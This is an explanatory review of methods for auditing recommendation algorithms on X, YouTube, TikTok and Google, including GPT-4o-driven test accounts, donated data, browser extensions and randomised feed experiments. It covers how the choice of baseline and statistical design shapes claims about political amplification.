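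Two accounts that follow the same π can still act differently. If X showed the older account one extra angry post in the first hour, the same rule would produce different clicks, and the feeds could drift further apart. The estimand includes that drift but excludes differences caused by how older and younger people behave, so it does not describe how toxic the feeds of real 25-year-olds and 60-year-olds are.

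Earlier audits, such as Boeker and Urman's of TikTok, used scripts to control their accounts. Morosini and colleagues instead used a language model, GPT-4o, with a fixed prompt. Each of 14 prompts described a persona by age, gender, city, race, education and one of the nine political types that the Pew Research Center uses to classify Americans. The model received each post with its counts of likes, reposts and replies, then chose to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. It had no memory of earlier posts.

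The plan was to run 80 accounts for each persona, or 1,120 in all. In each set, 20 accounts had a profile that matched the persona, and three further groups of 20 differed from it in one signal:

- Location: the network address pointed to a different place, usually in another state.
- Age: the birth date given at registration fell into a different age bracket.
- Gender: the display name suggested a different gender.

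Many accounts failed X's verification when the team created them, and only 826 of the 1,120 ran. They were active for 13 days on average between 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, and 28 November. The team recorded over 200,000 exposures, each a post shown to one account.

### What X's "For You" feed amplified

Each account spent four sessions a day on the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and four on the "Following" feed, which lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Morosini and colleagues defined amplification as

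amplification = (share in For You ÷ share in Following − 1) × 100%

| Content | Share in Following | Amplification in For You | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% |

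These are relative changes. Toxic posts had the largest amplification but rose only from 3.9% to about 5.4% of the feed. Political posts rose from 38.0% to about 43.4%, a much larger change in what a user sees.

The averages hide large differences between users. X's algorithm amplified toxic posts by 80.3% for left-leaning personas, while the change for right-leaning personas was −4.0%, which could easily be chance. It amplified right-leaning posts by 22% to 25% for both groups. It had almost no effect on left-leaning posts for left-leaning personas (−1.4%) but reduced them by 17.0% for right-leaning personas.

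The sample for these comparisons is 14 personas, eight on the left and six on the right, regardless of how many accounts each had. The researchers accounted for this by resampling whole personas to calculate the intervals, but with so few personas, this method tends to make the intervals too narrow. The selection of personas is also uneven. Four of the eight on the left belong to Pew's "Outsider Left", a young group with little enthusiasm for the Democratic Party. Three of the six on the right belong to the "Ambivalent Right", a group in which more people feel cold than warm towards Donald Trump. The gap in toxic content is large enough to take seriously, but it may not hold for committed partisans.

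X also influenced the chronological feed, so it is not a neutral baseline. Before the experiment, the language model chose whom each account would follow from X's own list of suggestions, and the accounts added only 13 follows in total during the experiment. The For You feed also includes posts from authors whom the user does not follow, so the ratio measures the effect of switching feeds, and ranking is only part of that effect.

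Because each account used both feeds, likes in the Following feed may have made the For You feed more similar to it. The researchers argue that this would only make their estimates too low, and that the estimates barely changed after the first week. But every later estimate includes the first week's data, which weakens the second argument. Between the first day and the end of the first week, the amplification of polarising posts fell from 48.4% to 32.8%. The researchers attribute early changes like this to X's algorithm learning about the users, but spillover between the feeds would produce the same pattern.

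### How strong is the evidence on age, gender and location?

To measure the effects of the profile signals, Morosini and colleagues subtracted each account's share of a type of content in Following from its share in For You. They did this for the five types in the table and for posts by authors with many followers. Three signals (age, gender and location) and six types give 18 effects. Averaged over all personas, two of these were significant at the 5% level. An older displayed age raised the excess of toxic posts in For You by 0.80 percentage points (p = 0.031), and a more urban location lowered the excess of polarising posts by 1.60 points (p = 0.024). Chance alone would produce about one such result in 18, and neither remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

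These null results do not rule out sizeable effects. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of a male name on political content runs from −1.45 to 3.25 points, and the For You feed's total excess of political posts is only about 5.4 points. X may also not infer gender from display names, in which case the accounts did not differ in anything its algorithm uses.

An average near zero can also result from opposite effects on different people. The researchers therefore estimated each effect separately for each persona, for a total of 14 × 3 × 6 = 252 effects. Of these, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 12.6 expected by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of getting 26 or more by chance would be below 1 in 1,000.

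But the tests are far from independent. Every right-leaning post is also a political post, so the outcomes overlap. Each persona's three changed profiles are also compared with the same group of about 16 accounts. If those accounts happened to see unusually few left-leaning posts, all three changes would appear to raise the left-leaning share.

The researchers call this analysis exploratory and rely mainly on a joint F-test for each type of content, which can account for the shared comparison group. The null hypothesis is that all 42 effects on that type of content are zero. All six tests rejected it, with F values from 1.49 (p = 0.022) to 2.02 (p < 0.001). The researchers conclude that the effects differ between personas. The tests show only that some effects are not zero, but the weak averages make a uniform effect unlikely.

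F-tests of this kind also reject the null hypothesis too often when groups are small, because they tend to underestimate the random variation between accounts. Here each combination of persona and profile has about 15 accounts. If the standard errors were 10% too small, the corrected F values would range from 1.21 to 1.64, with a significance threshold of about 1.38. The results for right-leaning and polarising posts would no longer be significant, but the other four still would be.

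A permutation test would settle much of this doubt. Since the team assigned profiles at random within each persona, it could reshuffle those assignments thousands of times and count how often 26 or more effects come out significant. One persona provides an accidental noise check. Its "changed" location was also in California, and the team assigned network addresses by state, so those accounts were practically duplicates of the comparison group. A planned duplicate group for every persona would have measured the noise floor directly. On the present evidence, X's algorithm probably responds to some profile signals for some users, but the results do not reliably show which signals or which users.

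### YouTube: where the trail starts

Amplification is measured relative to a baseline, and the other large audits chose different ones. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 test accounts. Each account was a fresh browser, not logged in, that YouTube could recognise by its cookies. It watched 100 political videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five groups ranging from very left to very right.

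The researchers estimated a video's politics from the people who had shared it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known figures on the left (L) and on the right (R) those people followed, and calculated

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

A video whose sharers followed 30 figures on the right and 10 on the left has a slant of (30 − 10)/(30 + 10) = 0.5. A slant of 0.6 or more counted as very right.

For the homepage, the baseline was accounts trained on centrist videos. The first recommendation was very right for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and 24.1% of the centrist ones, and very left for 58.0% of the very-left accounts. YouTube therefore mostly recommended what the very-right and very-left accounts had already been watching, but about 16% of the very-left accounts' first recommendations were still right or very right.

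Next, each account started from a randomly chosen video and followed the top "up next" recommendation 20 times. Among very-right accounts, very-right videos were 1.7 times as common at the first recommendation as at the start, and 1.37 times as common at the twentieth. Haroon and colleagues report the change from the start to the twentieth recommendation as a 37% increase. Between the first recommendation and the twentieth, however, the share of very-right videos fell by about a fifth. The jump at the first recommendation shows that YouTube's algorithm used the account's history, but the later recommendations give no sign that longer watching leads to more partisan videos.

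The recommended videos hardly became more extreme either. The average slant of the very-right videos that very-right accounts watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reported a rise from 0.78 to 0.83 and described the recommendations as increasingly radical. The 2023 paper calls the change small, which fits both increases better.

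The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of accounts encountered at least one such video on the trail. These figures are consistent, because with a 2% chance at each of 20 steps, about a third of accounts would encounter one. The researchers stress the 36.1% figure, but it applies to someone who accepts 20 recommendations in a row.

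### TikTok: equal shares or popularity

For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) set up 21 new TikTok accounts every week from 30 April to early November 2024. Nine first watched up to 400 videos that favoured the Democrats or attacked the Republicans, and nine did the same with videos that favoured the Republicans or attacked the Democrats. The other three watched no political videos beforehand. Software set the accounts' locations to New York, Texas or Georgia. For the next six days, each account watched whatever the For You page offered.

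Of 567 runs, 323 met the team's criteria. Three language models labelled the politics of each video from its transcript, and the team took the majority label. Only 22.8% of the distinct videos had an English transcript, but the team found no significant difference in partisanship between these and a large sample of the rest.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos that matched their own party than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos that matched the opposing party than Republican accounts did. Both figures are probably percentage points, since they add up to roughly the overall skew of 0.2 that the study reports. Democratic accounts received 26.9% of the recommendations of Donald Trump's videos, while Republican accounts received 15.3% of the recommendations of Kamala Harris's videos. Videos attacking the Democrats contributed more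 to the skew than videos praising the Republicans.

This skew is measured against equal shares for the two parties. But if Republican videos were more popular, an algorithm that ranked by popularity alone would also produce a skew. The researchers therefore simulated 48 alternative recommenders that drew videos at random in proportion to likes, comments, followers and other public measures. All of them produced a smaller Republican skew than TikTok's algorithm did. Most favoured the Democrats, so the Republican amplification is larger against most of these baselines than against equal shares.

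The 48 simulations cannot cover measures that TikTok does not publish, such as how long people watch. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated that, to explain the whole skew, such a measure would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as the best combination of comments, likes, plays and shares did. They consider this unlikely. But the public measures favoured Republican videos only slightly, so an advantage 9.4 times as large could still be plausible for viewing time.

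The training videos are a more serious problem. Many of the largest Democratic channels belonged to politicians, news organisations and late-night talk shows, while more of the Republican ones belonged to independent influencers. The two groups of accounts therefore differed in the kind of video they had watched as well as in its politics. The team's account, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, acknowledges that the supply of partisan videos was uneven and that the experiment inherited some of the imbalance. If TikTok's algorithm had learned that viewers of influencers sit through more political clips than viewers of talk shows, it could produce part of the skew without favouring either party.

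The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Yasir Zaki, a member of the research group, told PsyPost that the group had earlier found a left-leaning skew on YouTube. Haroon and colleagues, however, saw signs of a right-wing bias on YouTube. Even accounts they had trained on equal amounts of very-left and very-right videos got mostly right-leaning recommendations, though they ran only a little over thirty such accounts.

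### X again: accounts that follow both sides

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) examined which authors X recommends to users who do not follow them. Posts by those authors would never appear in the user's Following feed, so that feed cannot provide a chronological baseline. The study instead used 120 test accounts as its baseline. Thirty followed left-leaning media and Democratic politicians, 30 followed right-leaning media and Republican politicians, 30 followed a balanced selection, and 30 followed nobody. The accounts never liked or clicked on anything. From 2 October to 19 November 2024, software collected 9.79 million posts from their For You feeds.

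For each author, the researchers calculated an exposure E, the number of appearances per 1,000 posts, with more weight for posts near the top of the feed. The amplification of an author for left-leaning accounts was then

amplification = ((E_left + 1) / (E_balanced + 1) − 1) × 100%

Adding one to each exposure prevents rarely shown authors from producing huge ratios. An author whose exposure is 3 for left-leaning accounts and 1 for balanced ones has an amplification of 100%, while an author with exposures of 0.3 and 0.1 has only 18%. The weights are less convincing, because the researchers assumed that the top fifth of a feed gets 70% of the attention but took that figure from research on how views are spread over an account's videos.

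Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both saw more of their own side and less of the other than the balanced accounts did. Amplified authors gained 36.8% on average among left-leaning accounts and 30.3% among right-leaning ones. The accounts that didn't follow anyone saw more of the right than of the left. Among the 20 authors they saw most, those on the right had 30.2% of the exposure and those on the left had 12.9%.

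Ye and colleagues thus found that X's algorithm amplified the left for left-leaning accounts, whereas Morosini and colleagues found no such amplification on the same platform in an overlapping period. Both can be right. Suppose 12% of the posts in a left-leaning account's For You feed lean left and 18% lean right. The same feed gives a different answer with each baseline:

| Baseline | Left share in baseline | Right share in baseline | Amplification of left | Amplification of right |
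|---|---|---|---|---|
| The account's own chronological feed | 12% | 15% | 0% | +20% |
| The For You feed of a balanced account | 6% | 20% | +100% | −10% |
| Equal shares | 15% | 15% | −20% | +20% |
| Shares predicted from popularity | 16% | 12% | −25% | +50% |

A left-leaning user already follows left-leaning authors, so their For You feed can contain far more left-leaning content than the feed of someone who follows a balanced mix of authors, but no more than their own chronological feed. Comparing the For You feed with the chronological feed shows what would change if the user switched feeds, while comparing it with the balanced user's feed shows what would change if the user followed different people. Neither comparison can show that a feed is politically neutral, and an auditor who treats equal shares of left and right content as neutral is making a political judgement.

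The choice of baseline also affects real results. Going by the percentages that Morosini and colleagues report, the share of right-leaning posts in the For You feed was about 12.3 percentage points higher than the share of left-leaning ones. An equal-shares baseline would count that whole gap as bias, although 8.4 points of it were already present in the chronological feed, which has no ranking.

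Other researchers have built baselines from a rule of behaviour or from real users. To audit Twitter's follow suggestions, *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) compared accounts that followed only people Twitter suggested with accounts that chose whom to follow by a rule based on social endorsement. Twitter itself compared users with an algorithmic timeline to a group with a chronological one. According to Meßmer and Degeling's *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the algorithmic timeline amplified mainstream posts from the right more than those from the left. Only a platform can run that comparison on its whole user base.

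### Objections to test accounts

Meßmer and Degeling point out that even well-trained test accounts differ from people, because the auditor has to make assumptions about how users behave. The accounts of Haroon and colleagues accepted every recommendation. The researchers reply that such an audit shows what would happen if users followed the algorithm's suggestions, which is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes the result for a typical viewer's experience. Ye and colleagues deliberately kept their accounts passive, because clicks would have set off feedback loops, and left- and right-leaning accounts might have clicked differently, making the groups harder to compare. Their study therefore cannot show how the feed changes once a user starts to like posts.

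Liu and colleagues defend their use of scripted accounts by comparing it with a field study in which real users pressed a button to stop unwanted recommendations on YouTube. They accept that the field study is more realistic, but note that its participants could also watch more of the videos they had just rejected or press YouTube's own buttons. With test accounts, the researchers could be sure that each account used one button on one topic.

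Language models were supposed to make test accounts more lifelike, but GPT-4o opened replies more often than most people do. It read the replies to 57.1% of posts, ignored 37.1% and liked 5.8%. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that the model may react in biased ways, but argue that it only has to apply the same rule to every copy of a persona and behave realistically enough to trigger personalisation, not imitate people faithfully. The model's habits cancel out in a comparison between profiles if they add the same amount to both sides.

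This defence works for the effects of age, gender and location, except where a habit changes how strongly X's algorithm responds to a signal, but not for the amplification results, as the researchers partly concede. The prompt told the model to read the replies if it was curious about what others thought. If the left-leaning personas often opened the replies to angry posts from the right, X's algorithm may have treated this as interest and shown them more such posts. That could explain part of the 80.3% amplification of toxic posts, and real left-leaning users might not behave that way.

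Another objection is that test accounts are new. Morosini and colleagues accept that X's algorithm may weigh profile signals differently for established users. It probably relies more on a birth date when it has little other information about a user, so if displayed age makes little difference for new accounts, it may well make even less for old ones. Newness is less of a problem for the finding that accounts following nobody saw more content from the right, because that finding is about what X recommends to new users.

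Platforms also look for automated accounts and block them, so the teams made theirs act more like people. On TikTok, the software paused for an hour after every ten videos. On X, the accounts waited between actions, started their sessions at random times and used residential IP addresses.

Blocking distorts a comparison if it affects one group more than another. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore matched Republican and Democratic accounts from the same state and week, and cut the longer run in each pair to the number of videos in the shorter one. Morosini and colleagues tested whether the time their accounts stayed active depended on the profile, and found no significant difference. They did not test this for accounts that failed at creation, because they regarded all copies of a persona as interchangeable. But of the 280 accounts planned for each group, 89 failed in the location group and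 61 in the comparison group. If X's checks were stricter for certain network addresses, the accounts that passed were not a random selection.

None of these precautions would reveal whether a platform had recognised the test accounts and given them a different feed. Researchers can tell when a platform blocks their accounts outright, though blocking can end a study. The TikTok team had planned to collect data until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but TikTok's bot detection stopped the collection on 11 November 2024, so the study cannot show whether the skew outlasted the election.

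## Records from real users: donated data, browser extensions and randomised feeds

A real account has years of history, and a platform has no reason to treat it as fake. Auditors can use such accounts by asking their owners for records of what they saw, but this gives auditors much less control over who takes part and what participants do.

### What each kind of record misses

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and give it to researchers. This copy may go back years and cover the phone app as well as the website. But it mostly records what the user did, such as searches, likes and videos watched, and usually leaves out posts that the platform showed and the user ignored.

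A browser extension, a small program that a volunteer adds to a browser, can record everything on the page, including posts the volunteer never clicks on, but it records nothing from before its installation and usually nothing from phone apps. Suppose someone scrolls past 100 posts on a phone and 50 on a laptop, and likes two on each. Of these 150 posts, the export might list only the four that were liked, and the extension would record only the 50 on the laptop.

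Some extensions also run searches the researchers chose, or load a second feed for comparison. Others change what the user sees. One algorithm in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) replaced the most political 20% of a user's feed with other posts, many of which challenged political stereotypes. Such an experiment tests the researchers' ranking, not the platform's.

In a randomised feed experiment, researchers randomly assign consenting users to one of a platform's feed settings and survey them afterwards. This can show how a setting affects people, which a record of their feeds cannot. But researchers can test only the settings the platform offers, and some participants will not keep to the one they were assigned.

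### Who volunteers, and what reweighting can fix

People who donate data differ from people who don't. Suppose a team wants to know how much of the average user's feed is toxic. Half of the platform's users are under 40, but 80 of the team's 100 volunteers are. Toxic posts make up 8% of the younger volunteers' feeds and 4% of the older ones', so the unweighted average across volunteers is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 4% = 7.2%.

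To correct this, the team can give each volunteer a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each younger volunteer then counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each older one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, and the weighted average is 6%. The correction costs some precision, because the result now depends heavily on 20 people:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 100² / 156.25 = 64

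Reweighting works only for traits the team has measured and that vary within the sample. Suppose that all the volunteers follow politics but only half of the platform's users do, and that following politics raises the share of toxic posts in a feed by 3 percentage points, whatever the user's age. Weighting by age would still give 6%, but the true average would be 4.5%. Measuring political interest would reveal the problem but not solve it, because the sample contains nobody uninterested in politics to weight more heavily.

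### Google results before the 2017 German election

Krafft and Zweig also worked on the Facebook study that ended in bans, but they had more success with volunteers. *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018) tested whether Google gave people different political information before the German election of September 2017. The news site Spiegel Online publicised the project, and volunteers installed the team's browser plug-in 4,384 times.

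The plug-in searched Google and Google News for 16 names (seven parties and nine politicians) six times a day if the browser was open. The searches ran in the volunteer's own browser, so Google could use any data it had about that person. Because every volunteer's plug-in searched for the same names at the same times, differences in what people choose to search for could not affect the comparison.

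The first Firefox version gave all its users the same ID, so the team had to discard the data it collected, about a third of the donated Google links. After further cleaning, 302,813 lists of Google results from 1,705 users remained for the last five weeks before the election.

Two volunteers who searched for the same politician at the same time had, on average, between 7.2 and 8.1 of about nine links in common, depending on the politician. For parties, they had between 4.7 and 7.0 of eight or nine in common. Many of the differences came from local pages. Results for the Greens differed by 3.1 links on average, but by only 1.0 once the team removed the pages of local branches. Removing these pages made little difference for the CSU, a Bavarian party, whose results differed by 3.7 links before and 3.4 after.

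The study had no duplicate accounts to measure the noise floor, so some of the remaining differences may have nothing to do with the user, and the figures would then overstate personalisation. Data cleaning lowered the figures, because the team dropped result lists in which German websites were not the majority, and those were among the most unusual.

Users' results differed most clearly by language. A volunteer in France who searched for the party AfD also got pages about the Agence française de développement, which has the same initials. Another, in Kaiserslautern, had a keyboard set to Russian and often got Russian Wikipedia pages that others in the city did not.

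Krafft and colleagues accept that their volunteers were not necessarily representative, but expect that a representative sample would show much the same degree of personalisation. That is plausible for the average, but the sample could easily have missed a small group with very different results. An experiment with artificial users in another country partly supports their expectation (Matter, Hodler and Ladwig, 2022, *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections*). Results differed substantially between users, and Google favoured local news and sites that a user had already visited, but it did not generally favour sites that matched the user's ideology.

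The plug-in's automatic searches also visibly raised the search volume that Google Trends reported for three of the names, including the left-wing politician Dietmar Bartsch. The team suspected that this hardly changed the results but had no way to check.

### Separating the algorithm's choices from the user's

Researchers can have every volunteer run the same search, but they can't give them all the same feed, because a feed depends on whom the user follows, when they log in and how far they scroll. If 40% of the posts in someone's feed are angry, the algorithm may have doubled the share from 20%, or 40% of the posts from the accounts they follow may have been angry to begin with.

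Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, compared what users saw with everything that the accounts they followed had published. An extension recorded the desktop feeds of 463 volunteers, while Twitter's data interface supplied the number of tweets published. For a group of followed accounts G, the amplification is

a(G) = (shown from G / (published by G × share of all followed accounts' tweets shown) − 1) × 100%

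Suppose the accounts a user follows publish 1,000 tweets and 100 of them, or 10%, appear on the user's screen. If far-left accounts published 200 of the 1,000 tweets and 30 of those appeared, their amplification is 30 / (200 × 0.1) − 1, or 50%.

Twitter's algorithm amplified far-left accounts by 21.8% for the 51 far-left participants. The 92 participants on the left or centre-left also saw 21.1% more from accounts close to their own views, and 31.4% less from accounts on the right. The 33 centre-right participants, by contrast, saw 23.8% less from like-minded accounts and 88.0% more from accounts further to the right. Because this group was so small, the 88.0% figure could be anywhere from 31% to 168%.

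These figures leave out tweets from accounts the participants did not follow, about 37% of the feed, because such tweets have no natural baseline. The omission matters because, for participants on the left, far-right content was about four times as common among those tweets as among the accounts they followed. A feed can therefore amplify the accounts a left-wing user follows while also adding far-right content from accounts the user does not follow.

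The baseline also does not fully separate the algorithm's effect from the user's own behaviour. Three quarters of the tweets shown were less than 12 hours old, so a friend who posted while the participant was usually online would have counted as amplified even in a purely chronological feed. Volunteers also received a personal report on the political diversity of their feed, which probably attracted people who care about politics. Bouchaud and colleagues do not claim that their results hold for Twitter users in general.

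In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) controlled for timing by collecting two feeds for each participant at the same moment. In February 2023, a browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected, while an overlay hid them from the user. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. The 806 participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

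The algorithm's selection contained more emotional tweets and more hostility towards participants' political opponents, and it left participants feeling worse about those opponents. After reading it, participants reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions in the survey. The researchers had expected them to feel happier but less angry, since companies want users to come back to their platforms.

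Even this comparison does not prove that the algorithm gave people something they didn't want, because someone may prefer the angriest posts from the people they follow but have no way to ask for only those. Milli and colleagues therefore asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, participants did not prefer the algorithm's choices to the chronological ones. A feed that the researchers built from these answers contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that confirmed the user's existing views. However, people's answers may reflect the kind of reader they would like to be rather than what they prefer to read.

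An earlier version of the paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), lists the accounts whose visibility differed most between the feeds. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared 1,236 more times in the algorithmic feeds than in the chronological ones. The next most amplified account gained 144 appearances. Reuters lost 518 and the *New York Times* 394. Part of the news organisations' loss comes from the chronological baseline, since an account that posts all day will often have a tweet among the ten newest. But Bouchaud and colleagues took the number of tweets into account and still found that accounts posting more than ten times a day lost 21.8% of their expected visibility.

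### The study behind the "ragebait" headlines

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measured whether X promotes posts that express values its users don't share. In August 2026, news reports based on the study said that X favours posts that make its users angry, which the study did not measure. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) said the algorithm "learns what you hate and shows you more of it".

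In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X installed an extension that collected their For You and Following feeds. They also completed a questionnaire based on a psychological theory of 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition and security. The researchers used a language model to label the values expressed in each post, then estimated how those values affected the chance that a post from a followed account would reach the For You feed. Posts about obeying rules, security and tradition were more likely to reach it, while posts about caring and concern for others were less likely.

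To compare these results with people's own values, the researchers used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.150 with the values that X amplified. The correlation with amplified values was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.199) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.037).

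The average for all users therefore depends on the party mix. It would be −0.135 with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and −0.170 with 46 Democrats for every 21 Republicans, the ratio in another sample of X users from 2023.

The amplified values appear to come from a single analysis of everyone's feeds, not a separate one for each user. If so, the negative correlation does not show that X learned what each person dislikes. An algorithm that promoted posts about order and tradition to everybody would produce the same result. The mismatch would be larger for Democrats if they rank those values lower.

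Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts Democrats replied to tended slightly against theirs (−0.070). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, according to documentation Twitter published in 2023. If Democrats argue with posts they object to, the algorithm may show them more such posts.

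The evidence for this explanation is thin. The analysis of personal engagement used 961 actions by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those actions were replies, there were only about 65 replies. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from the university where the team did much of the work, goes further than the paper by stating that users engage more with content they disagree with, although the paper found the opposite for likes and reposts.

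The partisan gap does fit the findings of *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, which used test accounts on X a few weeks later and found that the algorithm amplified toxic posts only for left-leaning personas. The gap may no longer exist. X's former head of product said that the company had since cut recommendations of enraging posts by an order of magnitude, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送"煽动愤怒情绪"的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026). Outsiders could test that claim by collecting the same feeds again.

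### Assigning the feed at random

None of these studies can show whether a feed changes its readers. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, with an experiment run in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. They recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed for about seven weeks and returning for a second survey, which 4,965 completed.

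Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off. They compared participants by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they kept to it, because people who ignore an assignment may differ from those who follow it. Among participants whose settings an extension recorded, 89% were on their assigned feed.

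Switching the algorithm on moved political opinions to the right:

| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

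All four effects of switching on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off are. On an index of all the policy and news questions, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

The effects of switching on and switching off differ, although one being significant and the other not would not be enough to prove it. Switching off had an effect of 0.017 on the same index (p = 0.453), which implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had simply undone the effect of switching on, the result would have been about −0.12, far outside that interval.

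Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow because of the algorithm and keep when they switch it off. In the feeds that the extension collected, the algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points and that of liberal posts by 1.0, and cut posts from news organisations by more than half. People new to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was then 9.0 points higher than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

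Another explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed are easier to influence in this way. They were older, better educated and more often white. The researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other, and the asymmetry remained. As with the volunteers, reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control over one's feed.

Because participants were randomly assigned to feeds, their decision to volunteer cannot bias the comparison between feeds, but it still limits who the result applies to. Participants were 46% Democrats and 21% Republicans, and the effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents. The average effect could well be larger among users with a smaller share of Democrats, though the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

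The result also changes how to read earlier experiments. In a large 2020 study, academics working with Meta switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and found no effect on their political attitudes. The algorithms could still have affected those attitudes before the study, because participants had already used them for years.

### Does YouTube lead people to extreme content?

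Critics have argued for years that YouTube's recommendations draw viewers from ordinary videos towards extreme ones. Early research supported them. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* describes one audit, which found that the links between recommended videos often led from milder "alt-lite" channels to more extreme "alt-right" ones. After YouTube changed its algorithm around 2019, Haroon and colleagues used test accounts to follow a trail of recommendations and found some increase in problematic videos along it. Two studies that started from real users reached more reassuring conclusions.

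*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) combined survey answers with records of what 1,181 Americans did on YouTube in 2020. A small group, most of whom had already scored high on resentment towards women or racial minorities, accounted for most of the exposure to alternative and extremist channels. These viewers often subscribed to the channels, which prompted YouTube to recommend more of their videos, or arrived through links on other websites. Non-subscribers rarely saw or followed recommendations for such channels.

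Viewing records alone cannot show what a heavy viewer would have watched if they had left the choice to YouTube. To estimate that, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, gave several automated accounts the same real person's viewing history. One account, the control, went on to watch what the person had actually watched next. The others, the "counterfactual bots", chose their next videos from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference measures the person's own contribution:

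user's preference = partisanship of the control's videos − partisanship of the counterfactual bot's videos

If the control's next videos have an average partisanship of 0.6 and the bot's have 0.4, the person's own choices added 0.2 to what YouTube's recommendations would have delivered. On average, the bots received less partisan recommendations and watched less partisan videos than the real users, and the gap was larger for people who watched a lot of partisan content. After a burst of highly partisan videos, real users also watched more such content than their bots did.

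The three designs estimate different quantities, so neither result contradicts those from scripted accounts. Let Y(h, c) be the share of extreme videos among those an account with history h watches next if it chooses by rule c. A scripted audit measures Y(h, follow recommendations) for histories the auditor invented. Viewing records give the average of Y(h, own choice) over the histories of real people. Counterfactual bots estimate the average difference Y(h, own choice) − Y(h, follow recommendations) over real histories.

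All three can produce different results for the same algorithm. For example, a platform might have 1,000 users who each watch the same number of videos. Twenty of them subscribe to extremist channels, and 70% of the videos they choose are extreme. Anyone with their history gets recommendations that are 50% extreme. For the other 980 users, extreme videos make up 0.1% of both recommendations and viewing.

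| Design | History | Next videos | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted account | Invented, full of extreme videos | Recommended | 50% extreme |
| Viewing records | Each user's own | Chosen by the user | 1.5% extreme, with 20 people watching 93% of them |
| Counterfactual bot | Copied from one of the 20 | Recommended | 20 points less extreme than the user's choices |

The scripted account shows what the algorithm offers a viewer with an extreme history, and the viewing records show how rare such viewers are. The bot shows that these viewers would watch fewer extreme videos if they only followed recommendations, although half of the videos they were offered would still be extreme. A journalist could cite a correct number to describe the platform as a radicaliser, as harmless or as a moderating influence.

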